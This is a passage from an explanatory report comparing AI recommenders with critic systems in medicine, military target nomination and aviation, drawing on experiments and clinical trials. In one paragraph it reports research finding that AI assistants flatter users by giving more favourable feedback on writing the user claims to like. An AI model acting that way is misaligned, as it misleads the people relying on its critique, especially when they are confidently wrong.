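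In medicine, average results tend to be better with recommenders. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which doctors assisted by language models outperformed unassisted doctors on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely, and publication bias may have inflated it. An earlier randomised trial of GPT-4 found no significant improvement over conventional resources.

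The formula treats w as fixed, which the sensor-to-shooter results contradict. Suppose a recommender improves from 75% to 78% reliability, and people check so much less in response that w drops from 0.50 to 0.20. The break-even point rises to 0.80, and people's accuracy falls from about 84% to 78.5%, below what they would achieve alone. This case is extreme, but it shows why testing the software by itself cannot settle whether people should use it.

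The formula also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people working alone are equally accurate whether or not the aid would have been right. In Skitka's experiment, the unaided students scored better on the events where the aid failed than on the others, and allowing for this raises the break-even point to about 0.80.

### Where the remaining errors fall

A recommender that passes the break-even test can still make some decisions worse. The table shows the number of errors in 1,000 decisions, using the same figures as before (u = 0.80, c = 0.95, w = 0.50) and a recommender that is 80% reliable.

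| | 800 cases where the advice is right | 200 cases where the advice is wrong | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the recommender | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| With the recommender | 40 | 100 | 140 |

Total errors fall by 60, but errors in the cases where the advice is wrong rise from 40 to 100. That rise matters mainly because those cases usually aren't a random sample. A brittle aid fails in particular kinds of situation, such as a gap between two growing storms or a target affected by intelligence that the software never received.

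With targets, the 200 cases might be mostly buildings whose recorded use is out of date. A recommender would then reduce mistakes about ordinary military sites but lead analysts to nominate more clinics, schools and homes. Overall accuracy would improve. Based on the numbers in the table, though, the recommender does more harm than good if a mistake about a clinic, school or home is more than twice as bad as a mistake about a military site.

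The experiments may overstate this danger for the clinic, because in most of them people had something that contradicted the bad advice. Skitka's students had accurate gauges, the icing pilots could feel how the aircraft handled, and the Tomahawk students had the intelligence briefing. An analyst who has only the old record may get the clinic wrong with or without a recommender. If so, w would be no lower than u, and the recommender would do no extra harm. It does extra harm if the analyst, working alone, would have looked further and found the health ministry's list.

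## How a critic works, step by step

The way a critic turns a person's solution into objections is easiest to follow with a medical example.

*An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, by Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, describes ONCOCIN, a program that helped doctors give chemotherapy according to research protocols, which specify the drugs, doses and timing. ONCOCIN began as a recommender, but doctors found it annoying to override a suggested dose whenever they wanted a slightly different one. So in 1983 Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted it to critique the doctor's own plan.

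Suppose a doctor is planning the next treatment for a patient whose blood counts have fallen. With invented figures, a critic like ONCOCIN would work as follows:

1. The doctor enters the problem, which here means the protocol, the blood counts and any side effects.
2. The doctor enters a solution, say 75% of the standard dose.
3. The critic evaluates that solution by working out its own dose, say 80%.
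4. The critic applies what Irandoust calls an acceptance threshold. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, a gap of 5 points produces no objection. If the doctor had entered 100%, the gap of 20 points would have produced one.
5. The critic turns each difference beyond the threshold into a message with reasons, and the doctor either changes the plan or goes ahead.

*Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems* (Silverman and Wenig, 1993) describes the fourth step as deciding whether a difference is worth bothering the user about. This looks easy with doses, because the difference between two doses is a number. If the doctor chooses a different drug, there is no obvious way to measure the difference between the plans, so the designers have to decide in advance which substitutions matter. Targets have the same problem, since the difference between two buildings can't be expressed as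 a percentage. Lowering the threshold for an alert catches more real errors but also produces more false alerts.

According to Irandoust, a critic needs a model of how an expert performs the task, a model of the errors to look for, a way to detect those errors and a way to notify the user.

### Comparing answers or checking rules

ONCOCIN became a comparative critic because it produced its own plan and looked for differences from the user's. ATTENDING, which Perry Miller built to critique plans for anaesthesia, was also comparative. It broke the anaesthetist's plan into goals and subgoals, then worked down from the top, evaluating each choice with its own solution generator.

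Anaesthetists often have to accept one risk to avoid another, so the critique also had to discuss these trade-offs. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) argues that this approach has advantages over software that in effect tries to tell doctors how to practise medicine. At the time, anaesthesia residents were using ATTENDING experimentally in their training.

A comparative critic produces its own recommendation internally and compares the user's solution with it. It therefore needs a complete statement of the problem, and any brittleness in its recommendation carries over into its objections.

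A comparative critic also treats its own solution as the standard. Some problems have several good but very different solutions, and Irandoust warns that the critic may object to a valid plan because it is different. If the two plans differ fundamentally, the critic can show that its own works well but cannot explain what is wrong with the user's. People might then start making their plans resemble the software's to avoid objections. The software would then influence them as a recommender does, even without showing a proposal first.

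JANUS, an analytical critic for kitchen design, used rules to find undesirable arrangements, such as a stove in front of a window. Because an analytical critic does not have to produce a design of its own, it can work with partial knowledge. Irandoust cites a study in which both amateur and expert kitchen designers benefited from the critiques of HYDRA, a related program with only 24 rules. Designers can also add a rule without disturbing the others.

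However, an analytical critic cannot detect problems its rules don't cover. A kitchen could satisfy all 24 rules and still be useless to someone in a wheelchair if none of the rules dealt with wheelchairs. The designer would see no objections, just as they would for a good kitchen.

A simulation by Kuilboer and colleagues, which Irandoust also describes, gives some idea of how well a critic can work with partial information. Human reviewers acted as the critic and commented on general practitioners' decisions using only the medical records. Over 87 visits they asked for more information 90 times, and the practitioners answered 64% of those requests. The reviewers then left 74% of their comments unchanged, changed the rest and added 15 new ones.

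The reviewers later revised about a quarter of the comments, which a critic that never asked questions would have left unchanged. But a critic that asks questions interrupts more often. The reviewers were also people, who can probably fill gaps in a record better than a set of rules can.

### The clinic under each type of critic

A comparative critic with only the old record would list the clinic as a target, so it would find no difference when the analyst proposed the clinic too. If a more careful analyst noticed the record's age and left the clinic out, the critic would report a missing target, and the analyst might then add the clinic. The critic might also object if the analyst proposed a bridge instead, even if destroying the bridge would stop the same supplies.

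An analytical critic that had the health ministry's list of clinics and a rule for checking targets against it would object if the locations matched. Without the list, it could still object if it had a rule about the age of the evidence, which might require confirmation of a building's use within the past 30 days. The critic could not detect that the building is now a clinic, but it could report that nobody has checked recently.

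A rule like this checks the analyst's procedure, so it does not depend on knowing the right answer. AIDA, a blood-bank critic that researchers later tested in laboratory experiments, had similar rules that checked whether users had gathered independent evidence. However, the 30-day rule would also flag many genuine military stores. And if nobody had thought to write it, the critic would not flag the clinic.

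Barry Silverman proposed testing whether the knowledge behind a solution is clear, coherent, workable and in line with reality. The analyst's proposal could pass the first three tests, with a clear description, a consistent folder and a feasible attack. It fails only the last, which is the hardest to test with software that has only records to work from.

Silverman and Wenig also distinguish information that an expert could use but has overlooked from information the expert does not know about. The date on the record is the first kind, so a short reminder might be enough. The ministry's list may be the second kind, in which case the critic has to explain what the list is and why it matters. The message "check sources" alone would be little help to an analyst who has never heard of the list.

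### When to interrupt and whether to suggest a repair

Designers have to choose whether a critic works during the task or after it. An analytical critic can check each step as the person takes it, while a comparative critic usually needs a nearly finished solution.

They also have to choose between an active critic, which interrupts, and a passive one, which waits for a request. JANUS was active, but its users could also ask it to critique the whole design. Irandoust cites a study in which designers often called on a passive critic too late, when repairing the fault had become expensive. But Gerhard Fischer, one of the developers of JANUS, and his colleagues found that active critics' interruptions could break professional designers' concentration.

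Fischer's group suggested interrupting when a choice looks doubtful and later choices are likely to depend on it. In target development, the critic might interrupt when the analyst labels the building a military store, before other staff have selected weapons or begun a legal review. If it objected only after nomination, several people would already have based their work on the label.

Silverman also points out that work in command and control is continuous and nobody announces when one problem ends and the next begins, so a critic has to infer this from what people do. Deliberate targeting avoids some of this difficulty because nomination is a formal step at which software could run automatically, but dynamic targeting has fewer natural pauses.

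Finally, a critic can either just name a fault or also propose a repair. A repair saves time, and people may find it more constructive than a bare objection. But it is also a recommendation, even though it comes after the person's own attempt. If the critic rejected the clinic and suggested another storehouse, the analyst could accept that building with no more checking than the first one received. Only naming the fault leaves the analyst more work, but it is probably safer in target nomination.

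### Critics for military plans

In the late 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, supported several projects on software to critique military plans. Most dealt with courses of action, the outline plans a commander compares before choosing one to develop in detail.

INSPECT, a tool from the same period, worked on air campaigns. In *On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems*, Valente, Blythe and colleagues explain that they built it with U.S. Air Force planners. The planners asked for suggestions rather than definitive answers, and they wanted each problem explained and a possible fix offered.

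A planner entered a hierarchy of objectives, from broad aims such as air superiority down to particular tasks. INSPECT then checked it for faults, including these:

- an objective that served no higher objective
- two objectives whose required order was contradictory
- a task for which no suitable aircraft was available
- a plan that left out a basic element of air power, such as protecting one's own forces

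The critic listed problems under three grades familiar to pilots (warning, caution and note). Valente and colleagues report that it found unintentional errors in every plan their experts produced, and that these would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

That result is striking for an analytical critic, but it comes from the tool's developers, who don't report how many errors there were, how serious they were or how many alerts were false. INSPECT also checked how the parts of a plan fitted together. It could have found that no available aircraft was suited to attacking the old storehouse, but none of the checks above would have revealed that the building was now a clinic.

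INSPECT also could not parse the objectives that planners typed as free text, so its developers created a restricted grammar with fewer than 30 verbs. The work had the unexpected benefit of making the experts examine their own habits. They decided to stop using "conduct operations" as an objective, since it describes almost everything in an air campaign.

Gheorghe Tecuci's group at George Mason University developed Disciple-COA, a critic that learned its rules from experts' examples. It judged a course of action against the principles of war and suggested improvements. *An Innovative Application from the DARPA Knowledge Bases Programs* (Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues, 2001) reports good results from several intensive studies. But according to a slide on a course-of-action critic from George Mason University, the system generated too many answers and should flag information for the commander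 to consider, without ruling plans right or wrong.

More detailed results are available for SHAKEN, a later DARPA project. *A Knowledge Acquisition Tool for Course of Action Analysis* (Barker, Blythe and colleagues, 2003) describes a 15-day trial with two retired US Army officers, one of them a lieutenant general. After a week of training, the officers entered three courses of action and wrote their own rules for judging them, producing 60 pieces of critiquing knowledge.

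The researchers then asked an officer to compare the software's critique of one plan with the critique he had written by hand. He scored it on 16 aspects of the plan, from −2 to +2:

| Score | Number of aspects |
|---|---|
| +2 | 8 |
| +1 | 3 |
| −1 | 4 |
| −2 | 1 |

The software did reasonably well on 11 aspects and badly on five. But the officer was judging how well it reproduced his own opinions from rules he had written. The trial did not measure whether the critique helped anyone make a better plan. Barker and colleagues were mainly testing whether officers could enter their knowledge without a programmer. They estimated that SHAKEN would need a few hundred rules before a commander could learn much from its critiques that was not already obvious.

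The trial also shows that an analytical critic, though it has no preferred solution of its own, can object to a sound but unusual plan if one of its rules is too general. SHAKEN normally required an attacking force to have three times the enemy's combat power. Aircraft attacking tanks need far less, so the program flagged such an attack until an officer added an exception with a ratio of 0.5.

Another mistake is more worrying for targeting. One officer wanted a rule that approved of plans with no attack on a city, but he entered one that approved of an attack that was not on a city. A plan with one attack on a city and another on open ground could satisfy the rule he entered, and he had not realised that the meaning had changed.

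Entering a course of action took one to two hours, and the officers wanted to do it in 15 minutes. They still thought a mature version could be very useful for checking tedious details, especially when commanders were tired or under pressure.

Canada's defence research agency explored critics for the stage at which staff develop and compare courses of action. *The Estimate Process* (Bélanger, 2006) documents how Canadian staff do this work, as preparation for designing such software. *Supporting Critical Thinking with Critiquing Systems in Military C2 Environments* (Irandoust and Boury-Brisset, 2005) proposes two kinds of critic. A generic critic would check plans against doctrine, and an experiential critic would retrieve similar past cases. For example, the experiential critic might show the analyst an earlier operation in which an old record had led staff to misidentify a building.

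Irandoust and Boury-Brisset recommend using critics in training, partly because they doubt that people under time pressure will examine their own decisions closely. They base their case on design and psychological research, not on a trial with military staff. If they are right about time pressure, a critic whose output users must read carefully would be least useful in dynamic targeting.

### When the critic is a language model

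A language model can take the problem, the person's solution and instructions about what to look for as ordinary text, and generate objections in free text. Planners would not need INSPECT's restricted grammar, and an analyst could submit a target folder almost unchanged.

Programmers already use critics of this kind. In 2025 GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, made automated review by its Copilot assistant generally available. Copilot reads a programmer's proposed change, comments on particular lines and often suggests a fix. When the feature became generally available, its comments could not block a change, so people still decided whether to accept it.

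The distinction between comparative and analytical critics is less clear when the critic is a language model. Given a list of rules, the model can test a proposal against them, as JANUS did. But it may also work out its own answer and object because the person's is different. The user may not be able to tell which happened, since the model's explanation does not necessarily describe how it reached its objection. Designers who want a purely analytical critic can tell the model to cite a rule for each objection, though it might still reach the objection first and pick a rule afterward.

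A language-model critic would receive a physician's answer and respond to it directly. Chanda and colleagues instead showed dermatology physicians a model's answer after they had given their own, so the physicians had to work out for themselves what was wrong with their answers.

The main advantage of a language model over rules is that it can raise an objection nobody anticipated, such as a mismatch between a photograph's caption and the written description of a building. A rule can catch a problem only if somebody foresaw at least its type. However, a language model is less predictable. Officers can read SHAKEN's 60 pieces of knowledge and find the badly worded rule about cities, but they cannot inspect a language model in that way, and it may produce different objections if they submit the same folder twice. It may also describe a nonexistent fault as fluently as it describes real ones.

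A threshold is also harder to set, because free-form objections do not come with a reliable measure of their importance. One approach is to have the model grade its objections. AI Consult, which the Kenyan clinic company Penda Health developed with OpenAI, checked clinicians' decisions during patient visits in 2025. It showed green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for problems that the clinician had to look at before continuing. The three grades are similar to INSPECT's, except that a model assigned them.

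Another approach is to use more models to filter the critiques. For the 2025 meeting of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, researchers had language models critique more than 20,000 peer reviews for vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Other models tested the feedback, and reviewers received it only if it passed every test. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews. The filters served as an acceptance threshold, but they were also language models, so they could miss the same errors as the models they were checking.

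The model also sees the person's answer before it responds, and may be swayed by it. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic found that AI assistants gave more favourable feedback on a piece of writing when the user claimed to like it. A critic with that tendency would be weakest when the analyst was confident and wrong. Designers could have the model assess the building before it sees the analyst's proposal, but that would make it a comparative critic again, with a hidden recommendation of its own.

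In the clinic example, a language model given only the old record might flag its date and prompt staff to check whether anyone had confirmed the building's use since, even without a rule about the age of evidence. If it could search other sources, it might find the health ministry's list or a local report of the clinic's opening. It might equally rely on the label, as the analyst did, and produce a well-organised paragraph confirming that the folder supports the nomination. That would be worse than simply raising no objection, because other staff might treat the paragraph as independent evidence when it came from the same record.

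## Laboratory experiments that tested critics

A group based at Ohio State University ran experiments to measure whether people made better decisions with the blood-bank critic AIDA (the Antibody Identification Assistant). The work on INSPECT and SHAKEN did not measure this.

### How technologists rule out antibodies

Some patients carry antibodies against other people's red blood cells, usually because of an earlier transfusion or a pregnancy. Each antibody attacks a particular antigen, a marker on the cell's surface. If such a patient receives blood with that antigen, their immune system may destroy the transfused cells.

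Medical technologists identify a patient's antibodies largely by elimination. They mix the patient's serum with samples of red cells whose antigens they know, and see which samples react. If a sample with antigen K does not react, the patient probably has no antibody against K, so the technologist can rule that one out. Technologists continue until the remaining antibodies explain all the reactions, then confirm the answer with further tests.

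The method can fail when a weak antibody causes no visible reaction even with cells that carry its antigen, because a technologist who applies the rule mechanically will then cross out the correct antibody. It can also fail when a patient has two antibodies and the reactions caused by one hide those caused by the other.

As a critic, AIDA left the elimination to the technologist and checked for four kinds of error:

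- ruling out an antibody without good grounds
- failing to rule one out when the results allowed it
- stopping before all the recommended checks were complete
- giving an answer that did not fit the test results

It gave this feedback while the technologist was still working on the case.

### The same knowledge as an assistant and as a critic

An early study by the group compared AIDA in two roles. As an automated assistant, it did part of the elimination itself, and people continued from its results. As a critic, it only responded to what people had done. On a problem outside AIDA's competence, the assistant caused new errors, but the critic did not.

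This is the AIDA study that bears directly on the choice between recommending and critiquing. The assistant completed some steps of the work without proposing a final answer, so it was not quite a recommender, but its partial results could do similar harm. If the software has already crossed out a weak antibody, a technologist may never reconsider it.

### A critic against no aid at all

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared two groups of medical technologists working through four cases, one with the critic and the other with no decision support. The group with the critic made far fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005). The researchers' full account, *Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support* (1999), reports that the critic eliminated misdiagnosis in three of the cases.

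AIDA's knowledge did not fully cover the remaining case. The technologists with the critic still tended to do better on it than those without, but Guerlain and colleagues call this only a "trend", so the difference could be due to chance.

This comparison shows that a critic can be very effective with professionals doing their own job, a claim that earlier work on critics had mostly supported with arguments about design. It does not show that a critic is better than a recommender. In the three cases AIDA could handle, a recommender with the same knowledge could presumably have displayed the right antibodies, and technologists who copied them would also have made no mistakes.

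The difficult case is more relevant to brittleness. In the experiments on gauges and icing, people did worse with wrong advice than they did alone (in the break-even formula, w was lower than u). If an aid helps when it is competent and does no harm when it isn't, people gain from it on average however often it meets a case it cannot handle, so it has no break-even point. AIDA may have been such an aid.

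However, the evidence is a trend in a single case, and a gap in an aid's knowledge is a milder failure than wrong advice, such as the false prompts that Skitka's aid gave students. AIDA lacked the knowledge to solve the case, but it still had the ordinary rules of the task and could use them to catch a technologist's slips. A rule about the age of evidence could help with the clinic in the same way.

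Guerlain and colleagues attribute the result to the order of work. People who use a critic do the task themselves first, so they have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning, and the computer can check theirs for errors. This explanation is plausible and fits what happened when AIDA acted as an assistant, but comparing critic users with unaided technologists cannot test it. A better test would give the same objections to people who had worked through the case and to people who had only read a colleague's answer.

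Guerlain (2002), in *Human-Automation Interaction Strategies*, later recommended critics for faulty or important conditions that are usually rare but need someone's attention. Guerlain also recommended letting people generate several solutions, by hand or with software, and having the software compare them, but added that these strategies are "by no means foolproof".

### Helping pilots before there is a decision to make

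*Beyond Recommendations*, the emergency-landing study by Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues, is one of the few studies that tested an alternative to recommendations on professionals.

The researchers divided 32 airline pilots among four versions of a tool, eight to each. One version recommended up to three airports in an emergency. Another, which the researchers call continuous support, highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight. A third highlighted possible problems during normal flight and recommended airports in an emergency. The fourth showed only the basic information, and only in an emergency.

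Every pilot faced the same three situations in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. The computer recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a good choice, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. Seven of the eight pilots without AI support also chose it, which left almost no room for either design to improve accuracy. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. The researchers expected pilots to resist the computer's choice of Casablanca, but 31 of them accepted it.

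In the third situation, which was the trap, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the computer recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. It did not account for the other flights to Hamburg, which would also divert to Hanover and could fill it. The researchers had told the pilots that the computer considered only what was in its table.

| Number of pilots, out of eight | No AI | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
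|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Rejected Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

This result shows the harm from a poor recommendation more clearly than the storm case in the 1994 study. The difference between one pilot and six gives a p-value of 0.02 on the researchers' one-sided test, or about 0.04 on a two-sided test. The two pilots who thought of traffic despite having recommendations had both started by ignoring them and working out their own options.

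The case for continuous support is weaker. Four bad choices out of eight with continuous support is not reliably different from six out of eight with recommendations alone (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.61). Only one more pilot rejected Hanover because of traffic with continuous support than with recommendations, and pilots with no AI did better than either group.

The computer's red highlights were part of the problem. They marked the slightly wet runways at Berlin, a good alternative. Pilots without the highlights dismissed the wet runways in a few words or did not mention them. Several pilots with the highlights found the red hard to ignore, though they knew the runways were safe. The colour had some of the effect of a recommendation against Berlin, although the computer made none.

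Continuous support did not slow pilots down. After the engine failure, pilots decided 85 seconds faster with recommendations than with no AI, 99 seconds faster with continuous support and 119 seconds faster with both. In the medical emergency, pilots with both decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.07). Many of the pilots with both had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan, while pilots with recommendations alone had to check it. When Hamburg was closed, pilots were not in a hurry, and they took about the same time with every version.

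Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the highlights, which one called "less patronizing". One pilot proposed a design much like a critic, in which the computer would show its recommendation only after the crew had decided. The pilot compared this to a captain who keeps quiet about a preferred airport so that the first officer will give an independent opinion.

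### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller suggested more generally that AI advisers should give evidence for and against whatever hypothesis the person is considering, an approach he called evaluative AI. Most AI advisers instead give an answer and then explain why it is right, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls "recommend and defend". *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes an evaluative tool that gives evidence for and against possible diagnoses of skin cancer.

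Evaluative AI resembles a critic because it responds to the person's idea. But it also gives supporting evidence, and the person can consult it before settling on an answer.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the approach on 302 people without special expertise. The participants had to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, using six facts such as its age and location. Behind the display was a model that calculated the weight of evidence each fact gave to each price:

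weight of evidence = log [P(fact | price) / P(fact | any other price)]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace, compared with 20% of the rest. The ratio is 3, and its logarithm, the weight, is positive, so a fireplace counts in favour of a high price. If the percentages were reversed, it would count against. Adding the weights for all six facts gives the total evidence for a high price.

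One group saw the model's predicted price and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the model was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Same wrong answer as the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
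| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

When the model was wrong, at most 26% of answers in the first group were right, compared with at most 47% in the third. These are upper limits because someone who disagreed with the model could still choose the other wrong price. The third group also did best on a score that is higher when people are confident in their right answers and cautious about their wrong ones. The differences in time could easily be due to chance. The experiment did not measure how much people liked each display.

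The result depends heavily on how often the model failed. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong on six of the 12, which favours any design that makes people less likely to agree with the model. Showing all the evidence lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points when the model was right and raised it by at most 21 when the model was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a better model, and those who disagreed with it were equally likely to be right in both groups, the plain recommendation would lead to more right answers than showing all the evidence once the model was right more than about 76% of the time.

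Many recommenders are more reliable than that, but the evidence display could still be the better choice where mistakes are as serious as nominating a clinic.

The display could also mislead people. For one house, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price and counted against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the price was high. The same could happen with the clinic if the software had only the old record.

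Another 95 people did the same task and explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for every price used the evidence more often than the other two groups, and some noticed when two prices had about equal support. People who saw evidence for a hidden prediction often ignored it, apparently because they could not tell what it was evidence for. Withholding the answer is therefore not enough to make people think about the evidence.

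*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation, but argues that the effort is worthwhile in high-stakes decisions when there is time to explore the options. Miller accepts that recommendations may be best for decisions made at scale. Every target nomination is a high-stakes decision, and a large operation may require many of them, so both arguments can apply.

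### Answering before the advice appears

A simpler way to protect people's own judgement is to make them answer before they see the computer's recommendation. This only requires changing the order of the screens.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of delaying a recommendation, with 199 people working online on a nutrition task. Some people had to answer first and could revise after seeing the recommendation. Others had to wait for it or ask for it. These methods made people less likely to follow wrong advice than showing the recommendation and an explanation immediately. But people gave the lowest ratings to the methods that reduced this error most.

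Experts who answer before seeing an AI's advice may give that advice too little weight. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing its findings were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and considered its advice less useful. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton's study of risk predictions found no significant difference in accuracy between answering first and seeing the advice first.

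These results are similar to those of the house-price experiment. Making people commit to an answer reduces the computer's influence generally, so they reject some good advice along with the bad.

As Zhang and colleagues point out, a delayed recommendation also gives people no help while they form their answer. It then leaves them to work out why the computer disagrees. A critic like AIDA can help at both stages, by catching a mistake as it happens and explaining what is wrong. The answer-first experiments may therefore underestimate how much a good critic could help.

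### A comparison using a language model

*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, came close to comparing a recommender with a comparative critic. Seventy clinicians worked on diagnostic problems. In one arrangement a language model gave its opinion first, and in the other the clinician made an assessment before seeing the model's. In both, the model then pointed out where the two opinions agreed and disagreed, and commented on each.

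Clinicians averaged 85% accuracy when the model went first and 82% when the clinician went first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. Both improvements over conventional resources were statistically significant, but the difference between the two was not. On this evidence, letting the clinician go first reduced average accuracy little, if at all, and there is no sign that it helped.

The trial was a poor test of protection against bad advice, though, because the model scored 90% on its own and so gave little bad advice. The comparison at the end may also have reduced the difference between the arrangements, because clinicians who saw the model's opinion first still received a critique of their own opinion.

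## Trials of AI that checks clinicians' decisions

AIDA reduced misdiagnoses in a laboratory, where technologists worked through a few cases that the researchers had chosen. In a working clinic, staff have queues of patients, and clinicians can ignore warnings or get them too late. Several groups have tried AI critics in medical practice, mostly by comparing clinicians who had a critic with clinicians who had no aid.

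### How Penda Health built its checker

Clinical officers see most of the patients at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. They have three years of training and a year's internship, and they often have no senior doctor to ask. AI Consult, the language-model critic with green, yellow and red grades, is the third critic Penda has given them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the design changed.

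Penda's first critic, from 2019, used fixed rules to give reminders about common conditions. Within a year, adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, though Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. The rules covered only a narrow range of problems. In 2024 Penda added a language model that commented when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The 2025 version runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medications.

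Penda had considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had to make red warnings harder to trigger, because early versions flagged incomplete medical histories too often. It added the green tick after noticing that clinicians who saw nothing on the screen would wait in case a warning appeared. Clinicians can ignore a yellow warning, and they can keep their decision even after a red one.

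### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half it ran silently, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, though their two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onward, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

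In the first month, clinicians often did not act on the warnings, and the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4%, which could easily be chance. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category still came back red. This share began at 35–40% in both groups. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The later 13% reduction in treatment errors is therefore the combined effect of the critic and Penda's management campaign.

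The physicians' ratings also give a measure of how well the colours matched the quality of care:

| Final colour in that category | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours ranked the visits correctly, but physicians still found a diagnostic error in a fifth of those that ended green. A clinician who took the tick to mean there was no error would often have made an error of omission.

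Penda's safety team reviewed one patient death in each group. In one group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool produced several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. This happened early on, when red warnings did not always appear properly, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain died after the silent version of the tool produced red warnings that the clinician could not see.

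Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the critic with no aid, but the study mainly measured what clinicians wrote down. The physicians on the panel read only the notes, and the tool encouraged longer notes. When two of them rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and only 39% of patients answered.

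### Whether patients fared better

The strongest trial of 2026 measured the same tool's effect on patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and being harmed by a missed diagnosis. The experts who judged each case did not know which group the patient was in.

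Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. They gave a plausible range of 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

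Again, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. A panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. There was no campaign to promote the tool this time.

The trial may also understate what the tool can do. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same company, so some clinicians in the control group may have already used AI Consult and learned from it. In the earlier study, the share of visits whose first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they were learning to avoid common mistakes.

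Individual patients can benefit even if the average outcome barely changes. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who says AI Consult helped her discover an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A trial of fewer than 10,000 patients could include several such cases and still show no clear difference.

The tool's advice was sometimes harmful, too. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu and several of the same researchers examined 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda was using the earlier version. They found harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of these ended up in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 records, the final notes fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first version. By this count, the tool did more good than harm, but not by a large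 margin.

Other trials have found a similar gap between a critic's accuracy and its results. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, found that about three-quarters favoured the AI. The prediction and decision-support tools with neutral or mixed results had often interrupted clinicians with alerts. In one of these trials, Wright and colleagues used AI to flag diagnoses that seemed to be missing from patients' records. The AI found many more than standard practice did, but clinicians accepted few of the alerts and the quality of care did not measurably improve.

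### When a second doctor examines the same patient

The Penda panels judged most of the care from written records, but in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a physician also examined each patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on every plan, unlike AI Consult, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician next saw the patient independently, provided the actual treatment and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

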